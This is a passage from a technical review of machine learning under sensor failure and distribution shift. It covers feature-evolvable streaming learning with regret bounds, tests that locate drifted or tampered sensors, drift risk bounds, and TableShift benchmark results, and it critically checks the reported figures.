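In TabFSBench, models trained only on the remaining columns did better than frozen models whose missing columns were filled with mean values. *ActivityNarrated* (2026) finds the opposite for a model that describes a wearer's activity in words. With only wrist sensors available at test time, a model trained on sensors at 15 positions across the body ranked the correct description first in 29.8 per cent of cases, compared with 17.2 per cent for a model trained on the wrist sensors alone.

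The two results are compatible. The theory favours refitting when there is enough data to learn the best rule for the remaining inputs. A few wrist recordings may not be enough, and because sensors on the thigh or head record the same movements in a similar form, the model can learn patterns from them that also help it interpret the wrist data. By contrast, a bank customer's age does little to help a model interpret the size of a loan. The TabFSBench models were also at a disadvantage because they received averages in place of real values. An operator with many similar sensors and few recorded outcomes may therefore do better to keep the full training data and train the model to handle missing sensors than to refit it on the remaining sensors alone.

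Keeping the sensors' signals separate also avoids contamination. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) trains a separate model for each wearable sensor and combines only their final probabilities. Losing any one device lowers macro-F1 by less than 0.9 points. But separate models cannot learn how several limbs move together. The paper proposes exchanging information between sensors as a next step, which could reintroduce contamination. The ensemble also gives all sensors equal weight, so it cannot adapt when several devices fail at different times.

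### A fleet of 72 machines

Factories often have enough overlapping sensors that the failure of one is harmless. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) studied 72 machines in nine plants, each with 81 channels, to predict faults up to 30 days ahead. When non-thermal sensors were removed one at a time, detection rates stayed at about 94 per cent or higher. The paper describes the four thermal channels as less central to recognising faults.

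This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each machine has 38 channels of high-frequency vibration data and 18 of pressure data, so removing one channel tests a very mild failure. Poland and colleagues give no table of the results and do not explain what replaced the missing readings. The 94 per cent also comes from a different analysis than the main test. In the main test, on 15 machines it had not seen, the model caught 80 per cent of the cases that led to a fault within 30 days. Poland and colleagues distinguish between the two analyses and claim only resilience to isolated sensor loss.

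The main test also contains few real outages, because the researchers excluded every period with a gap of more than five minutes. This is a common way to obtain clean data, but it removes most real sensor failures and leaves mainly those the researchers create.

### What simulated outages leave out

When real sensors in the same area fail together, the model also loses the nearby readings that could best replace the missing ones. The experiment on Latent Channel Completion removed sensors at random from across the network, so every removed sensor probably still had working neighbours. The larger losses from grouped failures in wearables suggest that a regional outage would be harder to repair.

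Random removal also spreads failures evenly over easy and hard hours, whereas a storm can flood a detector just when traffic is hardest to forecast. Latent Channel Completion acknowledges this limitation and proposes tests on recorded outage logs.

Most of these experiments also treat sensor failure only as missing data. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses eight scenarios based on documented faults, including outliers, noise, drift and missing values. It also tests models on faults that differ from those used to make them robust, since a method may protect only against the kind of fault it was trained on. It reports error on clean data, error during a fault and relative deterioration separately, so that an inaccurate model whose error rises little is not mistaken for a robust one. The faults are still simulated, and how closely they resemble those in a given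 network depends on how well their size and frequency match.

Removal experiments tend to cover too little time for the network to change. The three highway data sets contain 91, 59 and 62 days of readings, and the test period directly follows the training period. Ridge reconstruction and completion both depend on the relations between detectors, which had only weeks to change. None of the tests includes the replacement of a failed detector with one that measures differently.

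## Experiments on data streams where new sensors replace old ones

When technicians install new sensors before the old ones stop working, both sets measure the same events for a while. *Feature-evolvable streaming learning* uses this overlap to keep a model trained on the old sensors usable after those sensors are gone. Hou, Zhang and Zhou (2017) proposed the method in *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* with a nature reserve in mind, where staff know roughly how long sensor batteries last and can install new sensors shortly before the old ones run out.

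The data arrive as a stream, one set of readings per round. In each round the model makes a prediction, the operator learns the true outcome, and the model adjusts its weights slightly. The old sensors report alone for a long period, and then the old and new sensors report together for B rounds. All the old sensors then stop at once, and the new ones report alone for T rounds.

When new sensors replace the old ones, a model trained only on the new sensors' data has almost nothing to learn from, while the old model was trained on plenty of data but no longer receives its inputs. The method runs both models and combines their predictions.

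### Reconstructing the old readings

Write x for the list of old readings and z for the list of new ones. During the overlap, least squares finds the matrix M that best predicts x from z:

M = (Σ z zᵀ)⁻¹ (Σ z xᵀ), summed over the B rounds of overlap

Once the old sensors have stopped, the old model predicts from the reconstructed readings Mᵀz instead of x. Chemists transfer calibrations between instruments in a similar way. The formula has no constant term, so it cannot represent a thermometer that reads two degrees too high unless the operator first centres the readings or adds an input that always equals 1.

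Suppose an old sensor X and a new sensor Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is r, and the outcome is X plus noise with a variance of 0.25. With a long overlap between the sensors, the reconstruction of X is r·Z, and the old model's mean squared error is 1.25 − r². The error is 0.35 when r is 0.95 and 1.16 when r is 0.3. When r is 0, the reconstruction is always the mean of X, which is the same as mean fill.

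The reconstruction also discards any information from the new sensors that does not help to predict the old readings. If the new set adds a wind gauge, the map uses wind only to estimate what the old sensors would have read. A model trained directly on the new sensors can therefore become more accurate than the old model once it has enough data.

### Weighting the two models

Both models keep learning after the handover, the old one from reconstructed readings and the new one from real ones. Unlike yearly fine-tuning, this adjusts them after every outcome. The combined prediction is

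prediction = α_old · f_old + α_new · f_new

where f_old and f_new are the two models' predictions and the weights α both start at 1/2. If model i has a loss of ℓ_i in a round, its weight for the next round is

α_i · exp(−η·ℓ_i) / [α_old · exp(−η·ℓ_old) + α_new · exp(−η·ℓ_new)]

The division makes the two weights add up to 1. Because the factors multiply from round to round, each weight falls exponentially with its model's total loss so far. The constant η sets how fast the weights change, and Hou and colleagues (2017) use η = √(8 ln 2 / T).

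With L for total loss over the T rounds, they prove that

L_combined ≤ min(L_old, L_new) + √((T/2) · ln 2)

This is a *regret bound*, a limit on how much worse the combination can do than the better of the two models. It holds for any sequence of readings and outcomes, and the operator does not need to know in advance which model will be better. Averaged per round, the limit falls from 0.042 over 200 rounds to 0.006 over 10,000. If both models predict badly, the combination may too.

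The proof requires each loss to lie between 0 and 1 and to be a convex function of the prediction. The experiments use squared error and logistic loss, which can both exceed 1. The bound applies to these losses only if predictions and outcomes stay within known limits and the operator rescales the losses to lie between 0 and 1.

### A handover in numbers

In this invented example, the new sensors report alone for 200 rounds, so η is 0.167. The old model has a loss of 0.2 in every round. The new model has a loss of 0.5 in rounds 1 to 20, 0.3 in rounds 21 to 40 and 0.1 after that.

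| After round | Total loss, old model | Total loss, new model | Weight on old model | Weight on new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 8 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 80 | 16 | 20 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 120 | 24 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 32 | 28 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 40 | 32 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The new model is better from round 41 on, but the old model keeps the larger weight until round 120 because the weights depend on total losses, which include the new model's high early losses. The combination's total loss is at most about 35, well below the bound of 40.3. Switching models after round 40 would have given a total loss of 24.

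A variant of the method tries to follow such a switch more closely. In each round, it picks one of the two models at random, with probabilities given by their weights. It also redistributes a share δ = 1/(T − 1) of the total weight equally between the models after every round, so that a model with a poor record can recover faster. Its bound compares it with the best single switch from the old model to the new one:

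L_selected ≤ L_best switch + √((T/2) · (2 ln 2 + H(δ)/δ))

where H(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). Hou and colleagues (2017) conclude that this bound is tighter than the one for the combination, because the best switch has at most the loss of the better model. That does not follow, since the added term is also larger. In the example it is 27.7 instead of 8.3, so the bound is 51.7. In the experiments, the two versions performed almost identically.

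### Results on artificial and real handovers

Hou and colleagues (2017) tested the method on 30 data sets, only one of which came from a real sensor replacement. They made nine by multiplying the columns of ordinary tables, such as credit records, by a random matrix and treating the results as readings from new sensors. Another 20 contained news documents in two languages, with one language's words as the old features and the other's as the new ones. The table gives average accuracies after the handover, calculated from the paper's results for each data set.

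| Data | New model alone | Old model, no further training | Old model, updated | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tables with artificial new features | 67.1% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| 20 sets of news documents | 87.8% | 78.0% | 81.4% | 87.9% |

The combination matched the better model in both groups without anyone having to identify that model in advance. On the artificial tables, the streams were too short for the new model to catch up, and reusing the old one added almost five percentage points. The document streams were much longer, and the new model overtook the old one after a few rounds, so reusing the old model helped at the start but made almost no difference to the average.

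The synthetic datasets favour the method because each new feature is a noise-free weighted sum of old ones, which guarantees a linear relation between the two sets. Real replacement sensors add noise, and their response may be nonlinear.

For the real data set, aerials around a room received the signal from a radio tag on a moving object, and the model estimated the object's position. Before the old aerials expired, the researchers put new ones beside them. The data contain 450 rounds from the old aerials alone, 40 from both sets and 450 from the new ones alone, with 78 old features and 72 new ones.

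A follow-up paper, *Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution* (Hou, Zhang and Zhou, 2019), gives the clearest error figures for this data set. With the full overlap, the mean squared error was 2.175 for the new model, 1.297 for the updated old model and 1.309 for the 2017 combination. Reusing the old model thus reduced the error by 40 per cent. The new model again did not catch up before the data ended, so this test supports the reconstruction but does not show the combination shifting its weight to the new model on real sensors.

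The new model was also a weak baseline, because it made one small update from each round and never reused that round's data. A computer can easily store 450 rounds and refit a model on all of them each time, which would probably have reduced the new model's early errors. A forest station that reports every ten minutes produces only about 52,600 rows a year, so there is little reason to discard its data.

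### Sensors that expire at different times

Sensor batteries rarely all die on the same day, so some old sensors may fail during the overlap. Their missing readings leave fewer examples for fitting the map. Hou and colleagues (2019) fill in these readings before fitting the map.

The method relies on the assumption that a few underlying patterns explain most of the old readings. If r patterns are enough, the table of readings has *rank* r. The method identifies the patterns from the earlier, complete data. In each round of the overlap, it finds the mixture of patterns that best fits the readings from the surviving old sensors, then uses that mixture to calculate the missing readings. This resembles reconstructing the readings of dead traffic detectors from those of live ones.

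The paper proves that the repair is exact, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of old sensors still working is at least

7 · μ · r · ln(r·B/δ)

Here μ is at least 1 and grows if a few sensors or rounds dominate the patterns. The result also assumes that sensors fail at random. For 40 rounds of overlap and a probability of 95 per cent, the formula requires at least 47 working sensors for one pattern and 104 for two. The radio data have 78 old features, so the guarantee covers them at this probability only if a single pattern explains all the data. The repair may still work with fewer sensors, but without this guarantee.

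The radio data had a complete overlap, so the researchers deleted readings from it to simulate early failures. The table gives mean squared errors after the handover.

| Overlap | New model alone | Old model, no further training | Old model, updated | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.175 | 1.641 | 1.297 | 1.304 |
| With early failures | 2.175 | 2.177 | 1.719 | 1.724 |
| With early failures, repaired | 2.175 | 1.992 | 1.575 | 1.581 |

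The repair recovered about a third of the accuracy that the combination had lost. On eight artificial tables, it improved the combination by less than 0.1 percentage points. Hou and colleagues (2019) attribute the failures to data that is not low-rank, such as a table of chess positions whose columns do not share a small set of patterns.

The combination in this table uses a different weighting rule, which does not require choosing η and works with any number of models. An operator could therefore keep models from several generations of sensors. With a complete overlap, the combination's error is close to the 1.309 obtained with the earlier rule.

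### Few outcomes and little storage

The methods described so far need the true outcome after every prediction. This suits traffic forecasting, where the next hour's traffic soon becomes known, but at a forest station the outcome may not be known until a ranger reports weeks later. *Storage Fit Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams* (Hou, Yan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the outcome becomes known for only some predictions, 30 per cent in the main experiments.

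In the other rounds, the models learn to give similar predictions for similar readings. Training penalises the squared difference between the current prediction and the prediction for each earlier example, with a larger penalty the closer the readings are. Storing every earlier example would take too much memory as the stream grows, so the method keeps only a fixed number b of them in a buffer. Once the buffer is full, the new example in round t replaces a random stored one with probability b/t, which gives all examples so far the same chance of being in the buffer. The weights of the two models now depend on this penalty as well as on the prediction errors.

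The regret bound rises by about 41 per cent to √(T · ln 2). It applies to the combined measure of error and penalty, so it does not directly limit the number of wrong classifications.

When the task on the radio data was to predict one of two classes, the new model was right in 68.8 per cent of cases, the updated old model in 57.2 per cent and the combination in 69.0 per cent. When the task was to estimate a position, the old model had been far better than the new one. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the two experiments differ in task, type of model and supply of outcomes. The results do show that a map good enough for one task may be of little use for another, even with the same aerials.

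The similarity rule added only about 0.2 points on these data. Enlarging the buffer from 10 to 60 stored examples mattered more, raising accuracy from 54.2 to 69.0 per cent. The combination did not always match the better model. On HTRU_2, a table of 17,898 examples, it reached 91.2 per cent, while the updated old model reached 94.4.

### Surviving sensors in place of an overlap

Hou and Zhou's one-pass method uses a model based on the surviving sensors to carry over information from the old data, so the old and new sensors do not need to work at the same time.

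"One-pass" means that the computer reads each batch of data only once. The linear version keeps two running sums, one of products of pairs of readings and one of products of readings and outcomes. After adding a batch to these sums, the computer can delete the batch and still obtain exactly the same weights as if it had stored all the data.

One test used SensIT Vehicle, a three-class dataset recorded by a real sensor network. The researchers simulated a change of sensors by treating the first quarter of the 100 features as lost and the last quarter as new. With 60 training examples after the change, the method was right in 71.5 per cent of cases, compared with 65.3 per cent for a model trained on those examples alone. With 480 examples, the gap narrowed to 1.3 percentage points (72.2 against 70.9 per cent).

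All the competing models were trained only on examples from after the change, while the method also used 48,000 earlier ones. The comparison doesn't include the old model that used only the surviving sensors, so it shows that old data help, but not how much the new sensors contributed.

### When the overlap teaches too little

If lightning destroys a sensor before its replacement is running, the two never record at the same time, so there are no paired readings from which to fit the map. The 2017 method therefore suits planned replacements. Operators can create an overlap by installing new sensors early, but they then pay for two sets at once.

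Even a planned overlap may be too short to fit M accurately. With 20 new sensors, normally distributed readings and 40 rounds of overlap, the errors in fitting M roughly double the mean squared error of the reconstruction. With 200 rounds, they add about 11 per cent. If there are fewer rounds than new features, many maps fit the overlap perfectly, and the matrix in the formula has no inverse. The radio data had 40 rounds and 72 new features, so the software must have used some further rule to choose among these maps. The map still worked for estimating positions, probably because neighbouring aerials gave similar readings.

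The published results suggest that longer overlaps help. Hou and colleagues (2017) used 5 or 10 rounds of overlap on the artificial tables, and Hou and colleagues (2019) used 10 to 25. On the table of chess positions, the updated old model's accuracy rose from 62.1 per cent in the first paper to 73.5 per cent in the second, while the new model's stayed at about 61 per cent. Accuracy also rose on two tables of DNA sequences, by six and four percentage points. Other settings may have changed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap length.

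The conditions during the overlap also matter. A map fitted to two weeks of data from June has no data from frost, so if a new thermometer responds differently in the cold, the reconstruction will be wrong in winter. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Feature and Distribution Evolvable Streams*, study streams in which the data distribution changes along with the features. Xing, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *One-Pass Feature Evolvable Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, note that the original method assumes a linear relation and use kernels, which can represent curved ones. A more flexible map generally needs more overlap to fit a curved response reliably.

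### Unpredictable inputs since 2024

More recent research often does not assume the overlap. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning under Haphazard Input Conditions*, review methods for streams in which features can appear, disappear or return in any round without warning. They caution that filling in values for a long-absent feature may mostly add noise. *Haphazard Inputs as Images in Online Learning* (2025) describes the older feature-evolvable methods as inapplicable to such streams because they require batches of data or features that change in some regular pattern.

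*packetLSTM* (2024) tests a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one round to the next. In the first experiment, a fifth of the features are present at the start and another fifth arrives in each of four later intervals. The second removes features in the same steps. The network outperformed all its competitors in every interval of both experiments, without a designed period of overlap between old and new features for learning a map between them. A third experiment brings back features that had disappeared, to check whether the network still benefits from what it learned about them.

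*Extension OL-MDISF* (2025) uses a copula, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other, to bring new features of different types into a shared representation. *Online Learning in Open Feature Spaces* (Schreckenberger, 2025) develops methods based on decision trees.

These methods apply more widely, but most of the evidence for them also comes from artificial changes. Of the 20 data sets that Agarwal and colleagues collected, 15 have gaps that researchers made by deleting values. The other five concern government restrictions, e-mail, film reviews and diabetes, so they provide little evidence about sensor replacement.

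Later papers from the same research group support the early finding that an old model can help a new one through its first rounds, though they mostly use the same data. The tests with unpredictable inputs neither confirm nor contradict this finding because they lack the overlap it depends on. In these experiments, the only evidence on handovers between real sensors still comes from one set of aerials in one room.

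## Statistical tests that locate the changed sensor

Most repairs, including Latent Channel Completion, need a list of the sensors that have changed. Dead sensors are easy to list because their readings stop. A sensor that has drifted or been taken over by an attacker may keep sending plausible values, so the operator has to find it by comparing readings from before and after the suspected change.

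The readings of the two traffic counters each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If counter 2 begins to send random values that have the same distribution as before but are unrelated to the traffic, a test of each counter's own distribution detects no change. A joint test, which compares the old pairs of readings with the new ones, detects that the correlation has fallen to 0, but it does not show which counter is at fault.

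### Testing each sensor against the others

Kulinski and colleagues use their definition of a shifted sensor to test each sensor j separately. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of its reading x_j, given the readings x_−j of all the other sensors, is unchanged for every value of x_−j. When counter 1 read 2, counter 2 used to average 1.6, with a variance of 0.36. Now it averages 0, with a variance of 1, so the hypothesis is false for counter 2.

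To measure the difference between the two conditional distributions, the test uses the *score*, which is the slope of the logarithm of the probability density. The joint density splits into

log p(x) = log p(x_j | x_−j) + log p(x_−j)

and the last term does not depend on x_j. The slope of the joint density along x_j is therefore also the slope of the conditional density, and one model of the joint distribution gives the slopes for all sensors at once. The statistic for sensor j is

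γ_j = average of [∂ log p_target(x)/∂x_j − ∂ log p_source(x)/∂x_j]²

taken over both old and new readings.

In the two-counter example, with normally distributed readings, γ is 4.9 for both counters. Each has lost its relation to the other, so the test cannot identify which one changed. With a third counter, it can. If every pair had a correlation of 0.8 before counter 2 changed, γ is 8.5 for counter 2 and 2.4 for each of the other two.

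The intact counters also have nonzero scores, because counter 2 no longer helps to predict them. Their null hypotheses are therefore false too, and a significant result does not by itself identify the faulty sensor. Kulinski and colleagues first raise an alarm if any sensor's γ exceeds its threshold, then name the sensor with the largest γ as the faulty one. To set the thresholds, they pool the old and new readings, repeatedly draw two random samples from the pool, and record how large γ becomes by chance.

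### Detection and localisation rates

The main simulations had 25 sensors, linked in four patterns. Kulinski and colleagues simulated an attack by shuffling one sensor's readings, which preserves their distribution but breaks their relation to the other sensors. They varied the strength of that relation, measured as *mutual information*. The second column of the table converts this to the share of a sensor's variance that the others can predict, using the formula for normally distributed data and assuming that mutual information is in nats, the usual unit. Precision is the share of alarms that named the right sensor, and recall is the share of attacks for which the test named the right sensor.

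| Mutual information | Predictable share of variance | Precision | Recall | Recall when testing each sensor's own distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The links in these simulations are weak, and neighbouring sensors in a dense network are often much more closely related. Each score-based test took 0.04 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a method that estimates the conditional distributions from similar past readings.

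Locating several attacked sensors was harder. With three of the 25 under attack and a mutual information of 0.2, the test detected every attack but located only 50 to 81 per cent of the attacked sensors, depending on how the sensors were linked, even though it was given the number of attacked sensors in advance. Across simulations with two to five attacked sensors, attacks on more sensors were slightly easier to detect, but the attacked sensors were harder to locate.

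In a continuous stream, the operator also has to choose the window, which is the number of recent readings to compare with the old ones. With a window of 400 readings, the test caught every simulated attack on three sensors, and 72 to 80 per cent of its alarms were correct. With longer windows, it generally found more of the attacked sensors but gave more false alarms. At the forest station, which reports every ten minutes, 400 readings take almost three days to collect.

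All these tests assume that the attacker controls only some of the sensors and cannot see the rest. They likewise have little to detect if ageing makes all the thermometers in a network drift upwards together, because the relations between their readings barely change.

### Natural drift in real recordings

Kulinski and colleagues also simulated attacks in three real data sets: measurements from a house, readings from gas sensors, and daily Covid-19 deaths in ten US jurisdictions. With the thresholds described above, the test raised an alarm in every trial, with or without an attack, because the data change naturally over time. They then set the thresholds using continuous stretches of clean data, so that ordinary changes would not cause alarms. The table shows the results for their more flexible model of the joint distribution. For comparison, they repeated the test after shuffling the rows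 of each data set, which removes changes over time but keeps the relations between sensors.

| Data | Attacks detected, original order | Attacks located, original order | Attacks detected, shuffled | Attacks located, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 63% | 4% | 94% | 77% |
| Gas sensors | 5% | 2% | 100% | 70% |
| Covid-19 deaths | 0% | 0% | 66% | 31% |

The relations between real sensors are evidently strong enough for the test to work, but natural changes can hide the attacks. Even the 63 per cent for the house is a modest result, because only 55 per cent of the alarms were correct. Half of the trials contained an attack, so alarms raised at random would have been correct about 50 per cent of the time.

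The researchers had also replaced each reading with its change since the previous one to reduce the effect of time. This removes constant offsets, so a replacement thermometer that always reads two degrees too high would look normal except for a single jump on the day of the swap.

### Classifiers that find changed columns

A classifier can also serve as a statistical test. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2023) presents DataFix, which trains a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to tell old rows from new ones. If the forest does no better than chance on rows it has not seen, DataFix reports no change. Otherwise, it removes the columns the forest relied on most and trains a new forest on the rest. It repeats this until the forest can hardly tell the rows apart or half of the columns are gone. Finally,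 it looks for the point where further removals stopped helping and restores the columns removed after it.

The experiments used 12 data sets with between 8 and 198,473 columns, and changed 5, 10 or 25 per cent of the columns in ten different ways. DataFix located the changed columns more accurately overall than the tests of Kulinski and colleagues, even when those tests were given the number of changed columns. DataFix assumes that fewer than half of the columns have changed. Without that assumption, some changes are impossible to attribute. If two groups of sensors keep their internal relations but lose their relation to each other, either group could be faulty, as with the two counters.

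DataFix is slow on large tables because it trains new forests in every round. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) replaces this repeated training with FSL-Net, a neural network trained in advance on 1,350 data sets with simulated changes. FSL-Net compares summaries of the old and new data and gives each column a probability of having changed, without further training for each new data set. On the DataFix benchmark, it was about as accurate as DataFix and 36 times as fast on average. One table of medical data took DataFix up to 13 hours and FSL-Net two minutes. However, FSL-Net missed very small changes, such as random errors of a few per cent of a column's range. A sensor that has begun to age may produce errors of that size.

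Both papers split each data set at random into old and new data, then altered columns in one half. A random split removes seasons, trends and every other natural change over time. The results are therefore comparable to those for the shuffled columns in the table above, and they do not show how often either method would flag a healthy sensor when only the weather had changed.

### Detection and damage

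With enough data, a test will flag changes far too small to matter. Suppose counter 2 develops an offset of 0.05 standard deviations. The error of the frozen model X1 + X2 rises by only 1 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.2525. But with 10,000 independent readings from before the change and 10,000 from after it, the offset is 3.5 times its standard error, so a simple comparison of averages would very probably detect it.

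A test for changed sensors can flag a repaired column even when the repair is the best one for the forecast. If counter 2 fails, filling its column with 0.8·X1 gives the frozen model the lowest possible error, 0.61. But the filled values have a variance of 0.64 instead of 1 and lie exactly on a straight line when plotted against X1, so a classifier can easily tell them from real readings. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.36 would restore the old distribution but raise the error to 0.97.

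The correction step in DataFix aims to restore the distribution of the changed columns. It first fills them in three ways, using values from similar rows, a linear regression, and random draws from the old data. It keeps the version that a classifier is least able to distinguish from the old data. If the classifier can still tell the two apart, DataFix replaces the most suspicious values with candidates that look more like the old data. Barrabés and colleagues (2023) show that this brings the distributions closer together than 13 competing methods do. However, the closest match is not necessarily the most accurate input for a forecasting model.

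Their follow-up test supports the distinction. They trained models on corrected data and measured accuracy on untouched data. For a table describing molecules, accuracy was 96.4 per cent with the original data, 96.1 per cent with the changed columns filled with their means, and 95.7 per cent with DataFix. A column with a single constant value is very easy to detect, yet mean fill barely lowered accuracy because the intact columns held enough information. When the researchers removed the intact columns, accuracy fell to 50.0 per cent with mean fill, no better than guessing, and to 90.2 per cent with DataFix. A frozen model could lose more accuracy than these results suggest, since the models in this test had learned from the filled columns.

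### Estimating risk without outcomes

An operator would ideally know how a change affects accuracy before any outcomes arrive. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, addresses part of this problem by limiting how much a frozen model's loss can vary during deployment. Write r(t) for the average loss at time t, T for the length of the deployment, and v_t for the velocity of the readings, meaning how fast and in which direction they are moving. The *Jacobian* J is the list of slopes of the model's output with respect to each input. The bound is

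variance of r over time ≤ (β²T/π²) · ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(x_t)·v_t‖² dt

where β limits how much the loss can change for each unit of change in the output.

The product J·v_t is the speed at which the model's output changes. For the model X1 + X2, both slopes are 1, so if one counter drifts up as fast as the other drifts down, the product is zero and the forecast stays the same. A sensor the model ignores has a slope of zero, so its drift adds nothing to the bound.

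The proof first uses a standard inequality to show that the variance of r is at most T/π² times the integral of r's squared rate of change. It then uses the chain rule to write that rate in terms of how the readings move, and an assumption bounds the rate by β times the speed of the output.

These steps require the readings to change continuously, which excludes a sudden sensor replacement. The setting also requires p(y|x) to stay the same over time, but a drifting sensor changes p(y|x). The bound still held in one simulation that broke this requirement by letting an input drift while the outcomes stayed fixed. That result is encouraging for sensor drift, although the theorem does not guarantee that the bound will hold in such cases.

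The assumption about β can fail even under pure covariate shift. A model that gives the same forecast whatever the inputs has zero slopes, so the bound is zero, but its loss still rises if the weather moves into conditions where that forecast is less accurate. Landers adds a second term for this effect and tests it in 400 simulated runs, in which the simple bound always failed and the extended bound always held. Calculating the extra term requires knowing how p(y|x) varies with x, which an operator without outcome data does not know.

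Even a valid bound concerns only the stability of the loss, and a model that is always equally wrong has a stable loss. Landers trained a model to recognise five gases from 16 ageing sensors, with and without a penalty on steep slopes. Without the penalty, accuracy averaged over the gases was 57.6 per cent, and the variance of the loss was 0.646. Penalising slopes in every direction reduced the variance to 0.021 but lowered accuracy to 50.3 per cent. Penalising only the four directions in which the readings had drifted before deployment reduced the variance to 0.340 and raised accuracy to 68.0 per cent. Finding those directions required measurements of known gases at known concentrations.

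For monitoring, Landers proposes a hazard score that uses no outcomes. It multiplies the squared speed at which the average readings move by the squared steepness of the model in that direction. Landers tested the score on two tasks, predicting carbon monoxide from air-quality sensors and predicting electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco. Averaged over two or three periods, the score had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 with the size of the next change in loss. Speed alone had correlations of 0.17 and −0.34. The Tetouan figures rest on only six months of deployment, and a correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the variation in the loss unexplained. The score is therefore better suited to choosing when to collect outcomes than to estimating accuracy without them.

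## Benchmarks of reweighting and invariant learning on observed shifts

Benchmarks of observed shifts train models on records from some populations, places or periods and test them on records from others. Unlike benchmarks with artificial deletions and handovers, they test remedies against a real mixture of changes, but they seldom show which change reduced accuracy. Most published ones use tabular data about people, such as survey answers and hospital records.

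### Nineteen methods on fifteen tasks

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks. In one task, the model predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and is tested on patients who came to the hospital by a different route from those in training. In other tasks, the training and test data come from different regions, schools or types of health insurance. The accuracy of a well-tuned tree model fell by between 1.25 percentage points, when predicting income in another region, and 34.5 points, when predicting pupils' answers at other schools.

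These falls are a poor guide to how much accuracy drops under a typical shift, because the researchers kept only data sets on which tuned models lost a significant amount. Where several ways of dividing the data were plausible, they chose the one that lowered the accuracy of tree models most.

Nine of the methods do not account for shift: a plain neural network (MLP), three kinds of boosted trees and five newer networks for tabular data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) gives more weight to training examples with high losses, and group DRO does the same for whole domains, such as regions. Two more methods address changes in how common each outcome is. The last six, which include invariant risk minimisation (IRM), VREx and CORAL, are designed to find features or predictions that behave similarly in all the training domains.

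Gardner and colleagues report that accuracy falls less with the robust methods because these methods are less accurate before the shift, not because they are more accurate after it. The published averages may overstate even this reduction in the fall. The domain-based methods could not run on the task with 700 schools, so their averages leave it out, while the baselines' averages include its very large fall. The table below uses only the nine tasks that all its methods attempted, with averages calculated from the results for each task.

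| Method | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after | Fall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 80.5% | 4.5 |
| MLP | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 |
| DRO | 83.3% | 79.4% | 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4% | 77.7% | 4.7 |
| Group DRO on outcome classes | 81.8% | 78.0% | 3.8 |
| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | 5.1 |
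| VREx | 78.6% | 72.0% | 6.6 |

Compared on equal terms, IRM, VREx and CORAL start with lower accuracy than the plain network and lose more under the shift. The two forms of DRO perform almost the same as the plain network, which is consistent with the proof by Zhai and colleagues that reweighting barely changes large networks. Combining group DRO with three stronger networks on five of the tasks also gave little or no sign of a smaller drop in accuracy.

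The way settings were chosen puts the robust methods at a disadvantage. Each method had 100 trials, and the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out source data were kept. This rule favours settings under which a robust method behaves like ordinary training, though an operator without target outcomes would have to choose in much the same way.

### Accuracy before the shift as a guide

Across all tasks and methods, accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81. Part of this is expected, because a hard task tends to be hard in both populations. But the methods also ranked nearly the same before and after the shift, so choosing the model with the highest accuracy on source data worked well here. This rule may not extend to failed sensors, since it did not hold on TabFSBench's binary classification tasks once most of the features were missing.

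Gardner and colleagues also report that accuracy before the shift and the change in the frequency of outcomes together explain 99 per cent of the variance in accuracy after the shift. This is hard to reconcile with their own results for CatBoost, where an ordinary regression on the same two quantities explains about 74 per cent of the variance across 15 tasks. The higher figure probably comes from a regression without a constant term, in which variation is measured from zero rather than from the mean.

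### What a change in base rates does to accuracy

The fall in accuracy correlated at about 0.7 with the change in the frequency of outcomes. (Gardner and colleagues call any such change label shift, whether or not p(x|y) stays the same.) In several tasks, the change in frequency lowers accuracy by simple arithmetic. Sepsis was about to begin in 1.2 per cent of the source cases and 7.5 per cent of the target cases, so a rule that never predicts sepsis is right 98.8 per cent of the time in the source and 92.5 per cent in the target. Eleven of the twelve methods that ran on this task matched those scores to the nearest tenth of a point, and the twelfth scored 92.8 per cent in the target. The fall of about six points therefore reflects the higher frequency of sepsis and doesn't show whether any model worked well on the new patients.

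Methods meant for changing base rates often lowered accuracy. In predicting who has public health insurance, group DRO with outcome classes as the groups scored 77.6 per cent before the shift. After the shift it scored 36.4 per cent, the same as always answering "no", while the plain network scored 61.2 per cent.

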